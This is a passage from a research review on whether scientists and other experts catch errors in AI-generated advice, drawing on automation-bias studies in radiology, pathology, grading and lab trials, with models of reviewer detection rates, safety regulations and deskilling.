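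In a written test, an expert has already framed the problem using the right technical terms and the relevant observations, so a beginner can paste the question into a chatbot without understanding it. In the laboratory, the beginner has to notice that something looks odd, decide that it matters and describe it. Uploading a photograph is the easiest way to do this, but 40% of the participants with models never uploaded one. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models were also much more sensitive to badly written prompts than later models are.

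A partly correct answer also has different consequences in the two settings. Suppose a test had four questions on the ammonia titration, one for each flaw, and a chatbot got only the indicator question wrong. A student who copied its answers would score 75%. A student who followed the same advice at the bench would make up the acid safely and standardise it, but then stop the titration at the wrong point, which would ruin the measurement. This may be why people with models could lead at almost every step of the laboratory tasks without finishing the core sequence more often.

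Laboratory work also requires physical skills that are hard to teach through text. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues think demonstrations may teach sterile technique, or what healthy cells look like, better than a written conversation can.

But in a laboratory, dead cells or a missing product show that something has gone wrong, whereas someone who gives a wrong answer in a written test may never find out. The beginner still has to work out whether the mistake was in the protocol or the handling and, if it was in the protocol, which line was wrong. Judging by the notebooks, many could not. Specialists also do badly at this kind of diagnosis in tests, even when someone else has described the failure for them.

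A beginner can gain a great deal from a good model without becoming able to check it. A trial outside biology suggests the same. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues studied 573 consultants, giving some of them ChatGPT and training in using it for data science tasks outside their skills. Those with ChatGPT scored higher than the control group on three tasks, though not as high as expert data scientists. When they later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, there was no evidence that they had learned more than the control group. Following a chatbot's good protocols may likewise do little to prepare a student to notice a bad one, beyond what the practical work itself teaches.

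### What newer models change

The models in both studies are now more than a year old. Four new frontier models came out during the eight-week laboratory trial, according to METR. It recommends running a trial of this kind about twice a year. Active Site plans to repeat the study and has said it might include people at other skill levels, such as doctoral students. No laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models seems to have appeared yet.

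After seeing the first result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only 7% of people with models to complete the core sequence if the trial were repeated in 2026. That forecast may be too low, because Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in the cloning task, where nearly half of those who requested materials used the wrong ones. A higher completion rate would show that the advice had improved, but not that beginners had become better at catching bad advice, since they would see less of it.

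AI models still make poor decisions about experiments. In September 2026, the company Gamow Labs published *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a test of AI agents that is unrelated to LAB-Bench. In each of its 20 tasks, an agent received the real records of a drug discovery or genomics project and had to say what the laboratory should do next. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. The criteria were based on what the laboratory actually decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but reasonable choice.

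The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Yet Reilly and colleagues found that a one-sentence hint was enough to show that the agents had the relevant knowledge. An experienced scientist might give such a hint without thinking, by mentioning the one result that looks wrong, but a beginner would first have to recognize that result.

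## Whether experience protects against wrong AI advice in medicine and teaching

Laboratory studies rarely give junior and senior scientists the same wrong output, so they provide little evidence about how much experience helps. Medical researchers have made this comparison several times, mostly with radiologists, and economists have tested teachers checking students' marks. In most of these experiments, the advice was a single category, number or finding, which is much simpler than a laboratory protocol.

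### Radiologists reading scans

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists gave each image a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

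| Radiologists' experience | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were wrong, the most experienced of the three groups of radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, though they still got over half the images wrong. A supervisor who had only seen the groups work with correct suggestions would have missed this difference, because all three then scored within three points of each other.

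The least experienced radiologists were also the most swayed by suggested categories that were too high. In those cases, they averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, compared with 1.2 for the most experienced.

These percentages probably overstate the danger in a real clinic. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated, that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that no patient depended on the readings. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every image, so we don't know how they would have scored without one. Some of the gap between the two columns may come from correct suggestions raising the scores in the first, rather than wrong ones lowering those in the second.

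In a smaller experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with the false marks. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

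All three groups had rated about the same number of these scans as unremarkable when working alone. The experienced readers therefore differed from the others more in how they responded to a false alarm than in how they read the scans. But the figures imply only three readers in each group, so one or two who held unusually firmly to their own judgment could have produced much of the result.

Resistance to wrong AI advice may not take decades to acquire. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* compared early-stage radiology residents with advanced residents who had completed a dedicated rotation in breast imaging. Misleading estimates nearly halved the early-stage residents' accuracy on malignant cases, while the advanced residents' accuracy held steady. Both groups were still in training, and the advanced residents had practised on the kind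 of image used in the test.

Bad advice explained only part of the early-stage residents' difficulty. Even with accurate guidance, they gave the right BI-RADS category to only 44% of malignant cases, although they chose the right next step for the patient in 92%.

### Specialists who meet the AI halfway

Advice can also shift an expert's judgement without replacing it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (*Stuck on Suggestions*, 2026) asked 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. They judged 20 images without AI and then, at least two weeks later, judged the same images with estimates from a working AI system. They had a ten-second countdown for half the images in each round.

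The AI helped overall. Without the countdown, it reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. To count harmful changes, the researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for one type of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted readings, or about 7%, a specialist who had been on the correct side alone followed the AI to the wrong side. In another 29, the AI led a specialist from the wrong side to the correct one.

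The 7% can't be compared with the mammography results, because the 560 readings include those in which the AI was right. The rate would be higher among readings in which the AI was wrong and the specialist had been right.

The study also measured anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have seen. The researchers modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the specialist's earlier estimate (weight 0.55) and the AI's (0.44). With those weights, a specialist who said 20% alone and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would give a final estimate of about 29%, on the other side of the threshold. Some of this apparent effect may come from looking at the image again, since a second look can bring a specialist closer to the truth and therefore closer to an accurate AI.

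Moving partway towards advice is often sensible, because the average of two independent estimates tends to be better than either one. For example, a scientist who would have chosen an incubation time of 30 minutes could read the AI's suggestion of 60 and settle on 45. A scientist choosing between phenolphthalein and methyl red for the ammonia titration can't compromise in this way. Rosbach and colleagues also found that the pull towards the AI's estimates weakened when those estimates were poor, but did not disappear.

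More experienced specialists relied on the AI less. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), average reliance was 0.51. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, so specialists with more than 15 years of experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with less than five. Only two participants were in the lowest band, so the estimate for the least experienced specialists is uncertain.

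The countdown raised average reliance from 0.48 to 0.54. There were 19 harmful changes in each condition, but the average error in those cases grew from 19.4 to 27.8 points with the countdown. Experience therefore did not fully protect this mostly senior group from time pressure, although the study did not test whether juniors would have been affected more.

Specialists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, while those who were more confident in their AI-assisted estimates relied on it more. A supervisor who wants to know whether someone has a firm view of a protocol should therefore ask before that person sees the chatbot's version.

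### What the AI leaves out

Experienced readers can also miss a cancer because the AI did not flag it. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service, who read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader detected 71% without prompts and 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers looked at those cancers less often and for less time when they had prompts. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop would probably be smaller in ordinary screening.

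Experts who labelled passages of text for *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) were also good at correcting the machine's labels but less good at adding ones it had missed. When the machine had marked the right passage but given it the wrong label, the typical expert accepted that label only 17% of the time. Of the most important passages that the machine had not marked, experts with suggestions labelled a median of 58%, compared with 74% for experts working without any.

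A senior chemist might likewise object at once to a wrong method of standardising an acid, but read straight past its absence.

### Doctors trained in AI

General knowledge of AI does not reliably prevent these mistakes. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. For one group, the researchers put serious errors into the language model's advice on half the cases. The other group received the model's advice unaltered. The physicians could choose when to consult the model, but those exposed to the errors still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

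Maxim Topaz, who leads a Columbia University team developing AI for healthcare, used an AI tool to polish a paper, and the tool inserted an invented reference. Topaz knew that such tools invent references but did not notice this one until the journal asked about it (Fortune, 2026).

In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. A flawed protocol from a chatbot may therefore be no more persuasive than one from a respected colleague. Explaining the AI's recommendations may not help much. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

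### Teachers checking a colleague's marks, or an AI's

Unlike the physicians, teachers responded to the label, but only when the suggested mark was too low. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek schoolteachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, randomly labelled as coming from a colleague or an AI. Some teachers saw an exercise with four of the five answers right, which deserved 8, and the others saw one with a single right answer, which deserved 2.

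When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers' own marks were an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.6 if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the estimated effect of the AI label was 0.3 points, or 22% of the gap under the colleague label, compared with about 14% before adjustment. When the suggestion was too lenient, the gaps did not differ clearly, at 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for an AI.

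A teacher who accepted the suggested 5 would have been three points away from the fair mark. On average, the final marks were about half that far away in the harsh case and nearly two-thirds that far in the lenient one. These gaps are much larger than the effect of the AI label. The experiment had no group without a suggested mark, so some of the gaps may reflect teachers' own views on how many points each answer deserved.

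Lack of subject knowledge cannot easily explain the effect of the label, because a list showed which answers were right and wrong. The teachers had about 20 years of experience on average, and the effect did not vary significantly with experience. It was clear among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those who rated their technological skills highly, and close to zero among older teachers and those less confident with technology. But the estimates for some of these groups overlap, so the study is weak evidence that young or technically confident teachers are worse checkers.

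Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let harsh AI marks stand because they saw the AI as competent. But the study also reports that teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague, even when it marked harshly. There is better evidence that the AI label affected teachers' decisions than there is for this explanation of why.

### When a correction takes work

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,784 participants, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites. Participants checked greenhouse gas figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables from company reports. They corrected 82% of errors such as a misread digit and about 77% of errors where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31% of errors that they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure,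 although those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

Half the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and this extra effort discouraged corrections. They also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with 66% for the others. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference. Participants with more negative views of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions.

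Rejecting a step in a protocol creates the same burden, because the experiment cannot go ahead until someone finds a replacement. An expert may already know one, but these participants were online workers doing a task that required no specialist background, so the study cannot show how far expertise reduces the temptation to accept a doubtful step. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. This is a concern for specialists who can check a step only by spending two days running it.

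### Experts doing their own work

Many experiments on automation bias may overstate how much it affects professionals. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed studies of AI systems that give reasons for their recommendations. Nine studies found automation bias and four found little or none. Five of those that found it used online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, and two gave experts tasks unlike their normal work. Three tested experts on realistic tasks, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. The four studies that found little or no bias also tested experts on realistic tasks.

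That breakdown adds up to ten studies, not nine, so the exact counts are uncertain. The pattern is still plausible, because people paid per task have a reason to finish quickly, while clinicians have a reason to get a patient's diagnosis right. But most of the studies that found bias also asked people to predict the future, which is hard to check, so the type of participant may not fully explain the pattern. The radiologists in the mammography experiment are a clear exception, since they were specialists reading the kind of image they read at work.

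Professionals can also rely too little on AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists gave AI predictions less weight than they deserved and did no better on average with them. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians scored a median of 76% on difficult cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the US military academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice less often than the general public, but this did not make them similarly willing to accept correct advice.

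*Human-GenAI collaboration in clinical reasoning education* (Chen, Yang and Zhu, 2026) reviewed 28 studies of medical training, mostly of undergraduates. Twenty-four reported an improvement on at least one measure of performance, and nine reported over-reliance on AI. Many studies may not have looked for over-reliance, so these counts don't show how common it is among learners. One study of students, residents and senior doctors found that their confidence rose even when working with the AI had led them to a wrong answer. In another, general warnings that AI makes mistakes sometimes led students to discount good suggestions.

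### Having an answer to compare

Experienced readers seem to catch wrong AI advice best when they already expect a different answer, much as the statistics learners checked only the replies that conflicted with their beliefs. A chemist who titrates ammonia every week expects methyl red, so "phenolphthalein" looks wrong before the chemist has thought about pH. This would explain why false aneurysm marks swayed the inexperienced readers but not the most experienced ones, and why pathologists who were sure of their own estimates changed them less. None of these experiments tested the explanation directly.

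If this explanation is right, experience protects much less when an expert has only a rough expectation. A biologist who thinks a step takes "about an hour" may accept 90 minutes without noticing a conflict. A deadline leaves less time to form any expectation, and someone who does notice a conflict may ignore it because finding an alternative takes effort.

Readers could create the conflict deliberately by writing down their own answer before seeing the AI's. According to Ziadeh and Knoche, people rely more on the AI when they see its recommendations before forming a view, while forming a view first can help them use the AI better and make more accurate decisions. Chen and colleagues similarly propose that medical learners make an initial judgement, record how uncertain they are, compare their judgement with the AI's answer and verify any disagreement, but they present this as an idea that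 still needs testing.

Before asking a chatbot for a protocol, a specialist could spend two minutes writing down the main stages, the likely controls and three or four critical quantities. A first-year student might have nothing to write, which would at least show that the student needs another source before starting.

### From one image to a whole protocol

The radiologists could check a misleading suggestion against the mammogram in front of them. A protocol does not contain the evidence that its indicator is suitable or its incubation long enough, so the reader has to remember that evidence or look it up. The radiologists in these experiments were also doing a familiar kind of task, whereas scientists often ask chatbots about techniques that are new to them.

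A diagnosis is also a single judgement, while a protocol requires many. As an illustration, we can assume that readers caught each of the four flaws in the ammonia titration as often as the radiologists overcame a wrong suggestion, and that each catch was independent. A very experienced reader would then catch at least one flaw about 91% of the time, but all four only about 4% of the time. An inexperienced reader would catch at least one about 59% of the time and all four about 0.2% of the time. In practice, finding one flaw could change how carefully either reader checked the rest.

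Links between steps can make errors easier to find. In the titration, the volume of stock acid in the first step does not produce the concentration stated in the second, so a reader can spot the contradiction without already knowing the right volume. A reader can't check a single BI-RADS category this way. Links can also spread an error, because a wrong concentration at the start leads to a wrong answer at the end even if the calculation is done correctly.

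An experiment also produces a result, which may expose a mistake that every reader missed, but only after the samples are gone.

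## How much skill a checker needs

A laboratory that uses a chatbot's protocols would like to know in advance how many of them will contain a mistake that nobody caught. That depends on the reader's skill and on how many protocols had flaws to begin with. Suppose a share *e* of a chatbot's protocols is flawed. A reader flags a share *d* of the flawed protocols and a share *f* of the sound ones, and the laboratory uses only those the reader doesn't flag. The flawed share of the approved protocols is then

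*e*(1 − *d*) / [*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

The numerator counts the flawed protocols that get through, and the denominator counts everything that gets through.

For example, if 20 of 100 protocols are flawed and a reader wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, 72 of the 80 sound protocols pass the check.

| Detection rate | Flawed protocols approved | Sound protocols approved | Flawed share of those approved |
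|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 17 | 72 | 19% |
| 38% | 12.4 | 72 | 15% |
| 80% | 4 | 72 | 5% |
| 95% | 1 | 72 | 1% |

All these inputs are assumptions. The 15% is the statistics learners' chance of reporting a chatbot's error, and the 38% is the graduate students' score on BioLP-bench. Nobody has measured either rate on protocols written by a current chatbot. The readers who catch 80% and 95% of errors are hypothetical.

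The reader who catches 15% can barely tell flawed protocols from sound ones. Of the 11 protocols this reader flags, eight are sound, and the check lowers the flawed share by only one percentage point. The quality of the chatbot can matter more than the quality of the reader. If only 5% of the protocols were flawed at the start, just under 5% would still be flawed after this reader's check. That is slightly better than the result from the reader who catches 80% when a fifth are flawed at the start.

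The formula also counts all flagged protocols as discarded, but most people would try to repair them. Suppose the 80% reader tried to repair the 16 flawed protocols they caught and failed with a quarter of them. If the laboratory also used the eight sound protocols flagged by mistake, eight of the 100 protocols reaching the bench would be flawed, compared with four if it had discarded everything flagged.

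### Adding a second reader

A laboratory whose readers each catch only 38% of flawed protocols could have two of them check each protocol and use only those that both approve. If the two miss errors independently, they would approve 7.7 of the 20 flawed protocols and 64.8 sound ones, so about 11% of the approved protocols would be flawed, compared with 15% for one reader. They would also reject about 15 sound protocols, compared with eight for one reader. Four such readers would reduce the flawed share to about 5%, the same as one reader who catches 80%, but they would reject a third of the sound protocols.

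People with the same training tend to miss the same errors. Students who learned titration from the same manual may both fail to notice that phenolphthalein is the wrong indicator for ammonia. If the second reader catches only 19% of the flawed protocols that the first one missed, the flawed share of the remaining protocols falls to about 13%. If the second reader catches none of them and wrongly rejects more sound protocols, that share rises to 16%.

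The University of Maine's *Policies and Procedures for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* (1994), last amended in 2024, require the committee that reviews research with biological hazards to have at least five members with enough combined expertise to review it. At least two members must have no other connection with the university, and no member may review their own projects. The committee can bring in specialists on plants or animals.

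### What a missed flaw costs

Replacing a reader who catches 38% of errors with one who catches 80% lowers the flawed share of approved protocols by about nine percentage points. If a flawed protocol wastes an hour, the better reader saves an average of six minutes per approved protocol. If it wastes a six-week experiment, the saving is almost three working days, which would easily justify an hour of a specialist's time. Six minutes would not.

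A protocol for a routine buffer, a solution that holds pH steady, takes little skill to check. A pH meter shows a wrong pH within a minute or so. A tenfold error in concentration may hardly change the pH, but a reader can check the quantities in the protocol with arithmetic. A first-year student who can do the sum and use the meter has most of the skill required. The student needs more help if the buffer is for somebody's six-week experiment, because a mistake could then waste all six weeks.

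Average savings are a poor guide when a reaction releases heat and someone could get hurt. Suppose a protocol tells a chemist to add a reagent all at once instead of drop by drop, or to use ten times the tested quantities. In a flask of the same shape, ten times the volume has only about 4.6 times the surface area, so each square centimetre has to carry away more than twice as much heat. The failure may become obvious early, but only when hot liquid leaves the flask. Even the 95% reader approves one flawed protocol in 73. The laboratory therefore needs a reader who knows the reaction, along with a fume hood, a shield and a way to cool the flask, which still offer some protection when the reader is wrong. Rutgers University lists extremely reactive chemicals and unattended or overnight operations as examples of work that may need prior approval.

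A long cell experiment rarely injures anyone, but its flaws can be hard to see both in the text and at the bench. A wrong dose of a growth factor looks like any other number, and a missing control is easy to overlook because no line in the protocol mentions it. The poor result may not appear until week six. Checking such a protocol takes someone who has grown those cells. The laboratory can rely less on that person by adding early tests, such as a count of living cells on day two, which can reveal some flaws then instead of in week six.

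### Competence in official rules

Safety rules often require a competent person to assess the risks of an experiment, but they seldom define how competent that person must be. Under Britain's COSHH regulations on substances hazardous to health, for example, whoever carries out the assessment must be competent to do so, according to guidance for inspectors from HSE, the British workplace safety regulator. The University of Bath's *Using hazardous substances safely* describes a competent person as someone with adequate knowledge, training and expertise, for example in why protective measures fail. The University of Edinburgh (2025) makes supervisors and principal investigators, who lead research groups, responsible for ensuring their own competence. Neither university's definition includes a test of competence.

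*COSHH assessor competence requirements*, part of the British Ministry of Defence's JSP 375, states that assessors must have completed recognised training in risk assessment. Suitable people can usually understand the significance of departures from the written procedure, review technical literature and question existing arrangements. They should also know when to call in a specialist. Most of these abilities would help someone check a chatbot's protocol, although the document doesn't mention AI.

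In the United States, OSHA's *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018) defines a chemical hygiene officer as someone "qualified by training or experience" to give technical guidance, and doesn't restrict the person's job title. It requires employers to specify which laboratory operations need advance approval, and to inform and train employees before assignments that involve new kinds of exposure. Any protocol that introduces an unfamiliar chemical, including one written by a chatbot, could therefore require the employer to train someone.

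At the University of Maine, the biosafety officer or another approved person must observe trainees for at least 10 to 15 hours before the trainees can work independently in a Biosafety Level 3 laboratory, which is for dangerous microbes that people can catch by breathing them in. Observation is a sensible test of how someone handles a pathogen, but it may reveal little about whether they can spot a wrong incubation time in a written protocol.

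Rules written for AI are no more precise about who is qualified to check its output. The European Commission's guidelines on generative AI in research are non-binding and leave researchers fully responsible for what they produce with it, according to Szafrańska's *EU Commission Updates ERA Guidelines on Responsible AI in Research*. The Humboldt University of Berlin's *The European Commission has updated its Living Guidelines* adds that researchers should verify cited sources, factual claims and summaries. The UF Dutton Lab (2026), a University of Florida research group, requires "rigorous human verification" of all AI output. Its policy covers everyone from undergraduates to faculty but doesn't state who is qualified to verify what, although members with questions should ask the principal investigator.

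A laboratory that wants to know how often its readers catch errors would have to test them itself, using a mixture of sound protocols and protocols with planted errors. Twenty flawed protocols would be enough for a rough estimate. For a reader whose true detection rate is 80%, the standard error would be about nine percentage points, small enough to distinguish that reader from one who catches 38%.

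### Requiring someone to understand the protocol

Giorgino (2026), in *AI and the PI*, argues that someone in the laboratory must be able to explain, test, modify and justify everything of consequence that AI helped to make, because AI has made plausible work much easier to produce but hasn't reduced the expertise needed to evaluate it to the same degree. A trainee who just passes the supervisor's question to a chatbot and brings back the answer contributes little, and the supervisor can't tell from a polished result which alternatives the trainee rejected or which parts are in doubt.

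Giorgino draws on experience in computational biophysics and calls these views provisional. The case for understanding a procedure before using it is, if anything, stronger at the bench, because each test of a protocol uses up reagents and sometimes irreplaceable samples, while computational researchers can often rerun a program easily.

The "someone in the laboratory" who checks the protocol need not be the person who asked the chatbot. A stricter rule would require users to judge the output unaided, which makes most sense for a doctoral student working alone at night. Applied to everyone, it would rule out much ordinary science. For example, biologists extract DNA with commercial kits every day, and many of them couldn't explain what is in each bottle.

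A defender of the strict rule could answer that the manufacturer has tested the kit's instructions and thousands of people have used them, while possibly nobody has run the chatbot's protocol, so the reader's understanding has to make up for the missing track record. By this reasoning, the reader needs less understanding when the chatbot has reproduced a well-tested protocol, because a careful student can check it against the original. Giorgino similarly accepts extensive automation where correctness is easy to establish, or where a group urgently needs a result from a method it understands well. The standard is therefore hardest to meet for techniques new to the whole group.

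### Relying on reviews and trial runs

Laboratories already let people carry out procedures they could not fully justify, because others check the work. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, which describes an AI system for chemists called ChemCrow, notes that laboratories around the world restrict access to people with proper training. Drexel University's *Standard Operating Procedures* require a risk assessment in each written procedure and a review by the university's safety office before anyone uses it. If such checks work, a student can safely use a chatbot's protocol without having a specialist's judgement.

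A small trial run may be the best of these checks, because nobody has to notice an error in the text. Suppose a 38% reader approves a batch of protocols, and trial runs then expose 70% of the flawed ones in it and reject no sound ones. The flawed share would fall from 15% to about 5%, as low as with the 80% reader. In the ammonia titration, a student could first test a solution of known strength. With phenolphthalein, the result would be at least 10% too low. The student would know that something was wrong without knowing any indicator theory, though finding the cause would still take some chemistry.

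Trial runs are less useful for catching the more serious mistakes. A 10 mL test of a reaction may stay cool when a litre of the same mixture would boil over, and a six-week cell experiment may have no shorter version to try first.

Safety reviews have a different weakness, because reviewers look for harm. A safety officer reading the titration protocol might well catch the instruction to pour water onto acid, but has no reason to ask whether phenolphthalein is a suitable indicator for titrating ammonia. Safety reviews also vary in quality. *Application of large language models as decision support tools*, a study of industrial workers, cites research showing that workplace risk assessments differ substantially in completeness and rigour.

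AI-written text may make protocol reviews worse. *Proceed with Caution* (2026), a slide presentation from Michigan Tech's safety team, warns that understaffed teams "edit for style" when they should be checking each step. It gives no evidence of how often this happens, but the risk is plausible because people readily take good prose as a sign of accuracy.

A laboratory might also have a chatbot write the risk assessment. According to the University of Cambridge's *Why AI can’t write risk assessments (and why humans still matter)* (2025), staff in the chemical engineering department asked ChatGPT to assess an experiment with hydrochloric acid, and it produced a document that would be plausible for a secondary school. The staff had given it no other context, so the test was hardly fair, and a description of their laboratory would probably have helped. A better prompt would not remove the risk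 of using the same model for both the protocol and the risk assessment. A model that writes a protocol in which water is poured onto acid may also treat that step as normal in the risk assessment, which would then not be an independent check.

### When models are the better readers

Human review may seem unnecessary if a model finds more errors than a person does. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini, which newer models have since replaced, scored 45.1% on BioLP-bench, compared with 38.4% for people. In the trials of assisted beginners, people with access to models often scored lower than the models alone, so adding a person can make the result worse.

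Whether a weaker human reader is worth adding depends on how good the model is. Under the same assumptions as before, including 10% false alarms, a model that catches 45% of flawed protocols would pass a set in which about 13% are flawed. Adding a human reader who catches 38%, and whose misses are independent of the model's, would reduce that to between 9% and 10%. Out of every 100 initial protocols, the reader would catch about four flawed ones the model missed and wrongly reject about seven sound ones. That trade-off might be worthwhile before an expensive experiment.

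If the model caught 95% of the flaws, the same person would still reject about seven sound protocols but catch only 0.4 flawed ones, which is 19 false alarms for each flaw caught. A laboratory would do better to stop using that reader and reserve its specialists for the protocols with the most at stake. The argument against human review therefore holds when the reader is weak and the model is excellent, as long as the flaw is visible in the text.

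Some problems are visible only in the laboratory. *LABSHIELD* (March 2026) tested 33 models that process images as well as text on recognising laboratory hazards and planning safely around them. People trained in the field did far better than every model, and high scores on multiple-choice questions did not reliably predict safe behaviour. Newer models may have narrowed the gap. But even a perfect reader of protocols can't know that the fume hood is broken, or that the bottle on the shelf is 6 M acid instead of 12 M, unless somebody notices and mentions it.

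A model is also a poor check on its own work if it makes the same mistake each time. A model from another company might catch more errors, though models trained on many of the same textbooks could share some of them.

Using a model to check protocols would not remove the duty to manage the risk. Board minutes from HSE (2026) record that existing law already requires those responsible for a workplace to identify and manage its risks, including those from the use of AI. The person responsible might have to overrule the model in a rare, difficult case after years with no reason to practise checking protocols.

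### Losing skill, or never gaining it

People learn much of the judgement needed to check a protocol by writing protocols, running them and finding out why they failed. If a chatbot does the writing, a trainee gets less of that practice. Giorgino describes this as a double problem for junior researchers, who are the least able to recognise unsuitable output and also lose the work that would teach them to do so. Supervisors who delegate too much to AI can also become less familiar with their methods.

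Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, raise the same concern about surgeons. A trainee who always sees the AI's plan for treating a fracture before making one may become good at verifying plans without learning to produce them. They recommend regular assessments without AI, which they compare to airline pilots practicing manual flying in case the automation fails. They make this argument in an editorial and did not measure the effect.

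The best measurements come from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors that compared the three months before their centres introduced AI with the three months after. Across 1,443 examinations done without AI, the share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Sánchez points out that a seasonal change or a different mix of patients between the two periods could also explain the fall.

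A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among six experienced doctors, that share was 28.3% before using AI and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. But given the margin of error, the share could have fallen to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

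The seven less experienced doctors, who had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, found such polyps in 31.9% of examinations at first, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% after it was removed. After adjusting for differences between the patients and other factors, Pedersen and colleagues found no clear change between the first phase and the last. The AI helped these doctors while they were using it, but they apparently learned nothing lasting from it. The last phase came about 17 months after the first, on average, and one might have expected them to improve in that time even without AI. The trial had no group that trained without AI, so nobody can tell whether it held them back.

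Colonoscopy software prompts doctors while they examine the bowel themselves. A chatbot that writes a whole protocol takes over more of the thinking, which could make the loss of skill larger. But trainees who use its protocols still do the bench work and may learn from an experiment that fails, whereas a doctor may never hear about a missed polyp.

A research group might not notice that its readers are getting worse at catching errors. Suppose they went from catching 80% of flawed protocols to 60% over several years, while better models cut the share of protocols that were flawed from 20% to 10%. If the readers wrongly rejected 10% of sound protocols throughout, the flawed share of approved protocols would fall from 5.3% to 4.7%, and the group would have slightly fewer failures than before. The decline would show up only when the group tried an unfamiliar technique for which the model still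 got 20% of protocols wrong. About 10% of the protocols approved for that technique would then be flawed, roughly twice the share there would be if the readers still caught 80%.

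## How instructors have changed laboratory courses

When students use a chatbot for some of the writing in a laboratory course, they need another way to practise judging protocols. Some instructors have asked students to correct flawed text, verify references, compare a chatbot's answers with their own data, or run a procedure that a chatbot helped to write. Others have kept chatbots out of early courses. Most have published a description of the assignment and opinions of it, but few have counted the errors students caught.

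### Correcting a flawed text

Felicia Vulcu teaches a laboratory course on biochemical techniques at McMaster University in Canada. Before going into the laboratory, students write a statement of purpose explaining why they are doing the experiment, what they expect to see and what needs care. For the first statement, Vulcu has ChatGPT generate a deliberately bad example. According to McMaster University, the example has wrong experimental details, misused terms, poor style, missing reasons and incomplete safety information. Students explain what is wrong with it and then rewrite it.

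Missing reasons and incomplete safety information are omissions, a type of error that most experiments on students and chatbots have not tested. The rewriting makes students correct the flaws as well as notice them. However, the exercise gives little practice in checking the order of steps, because students work on a statement of purpose rather than a procedure.

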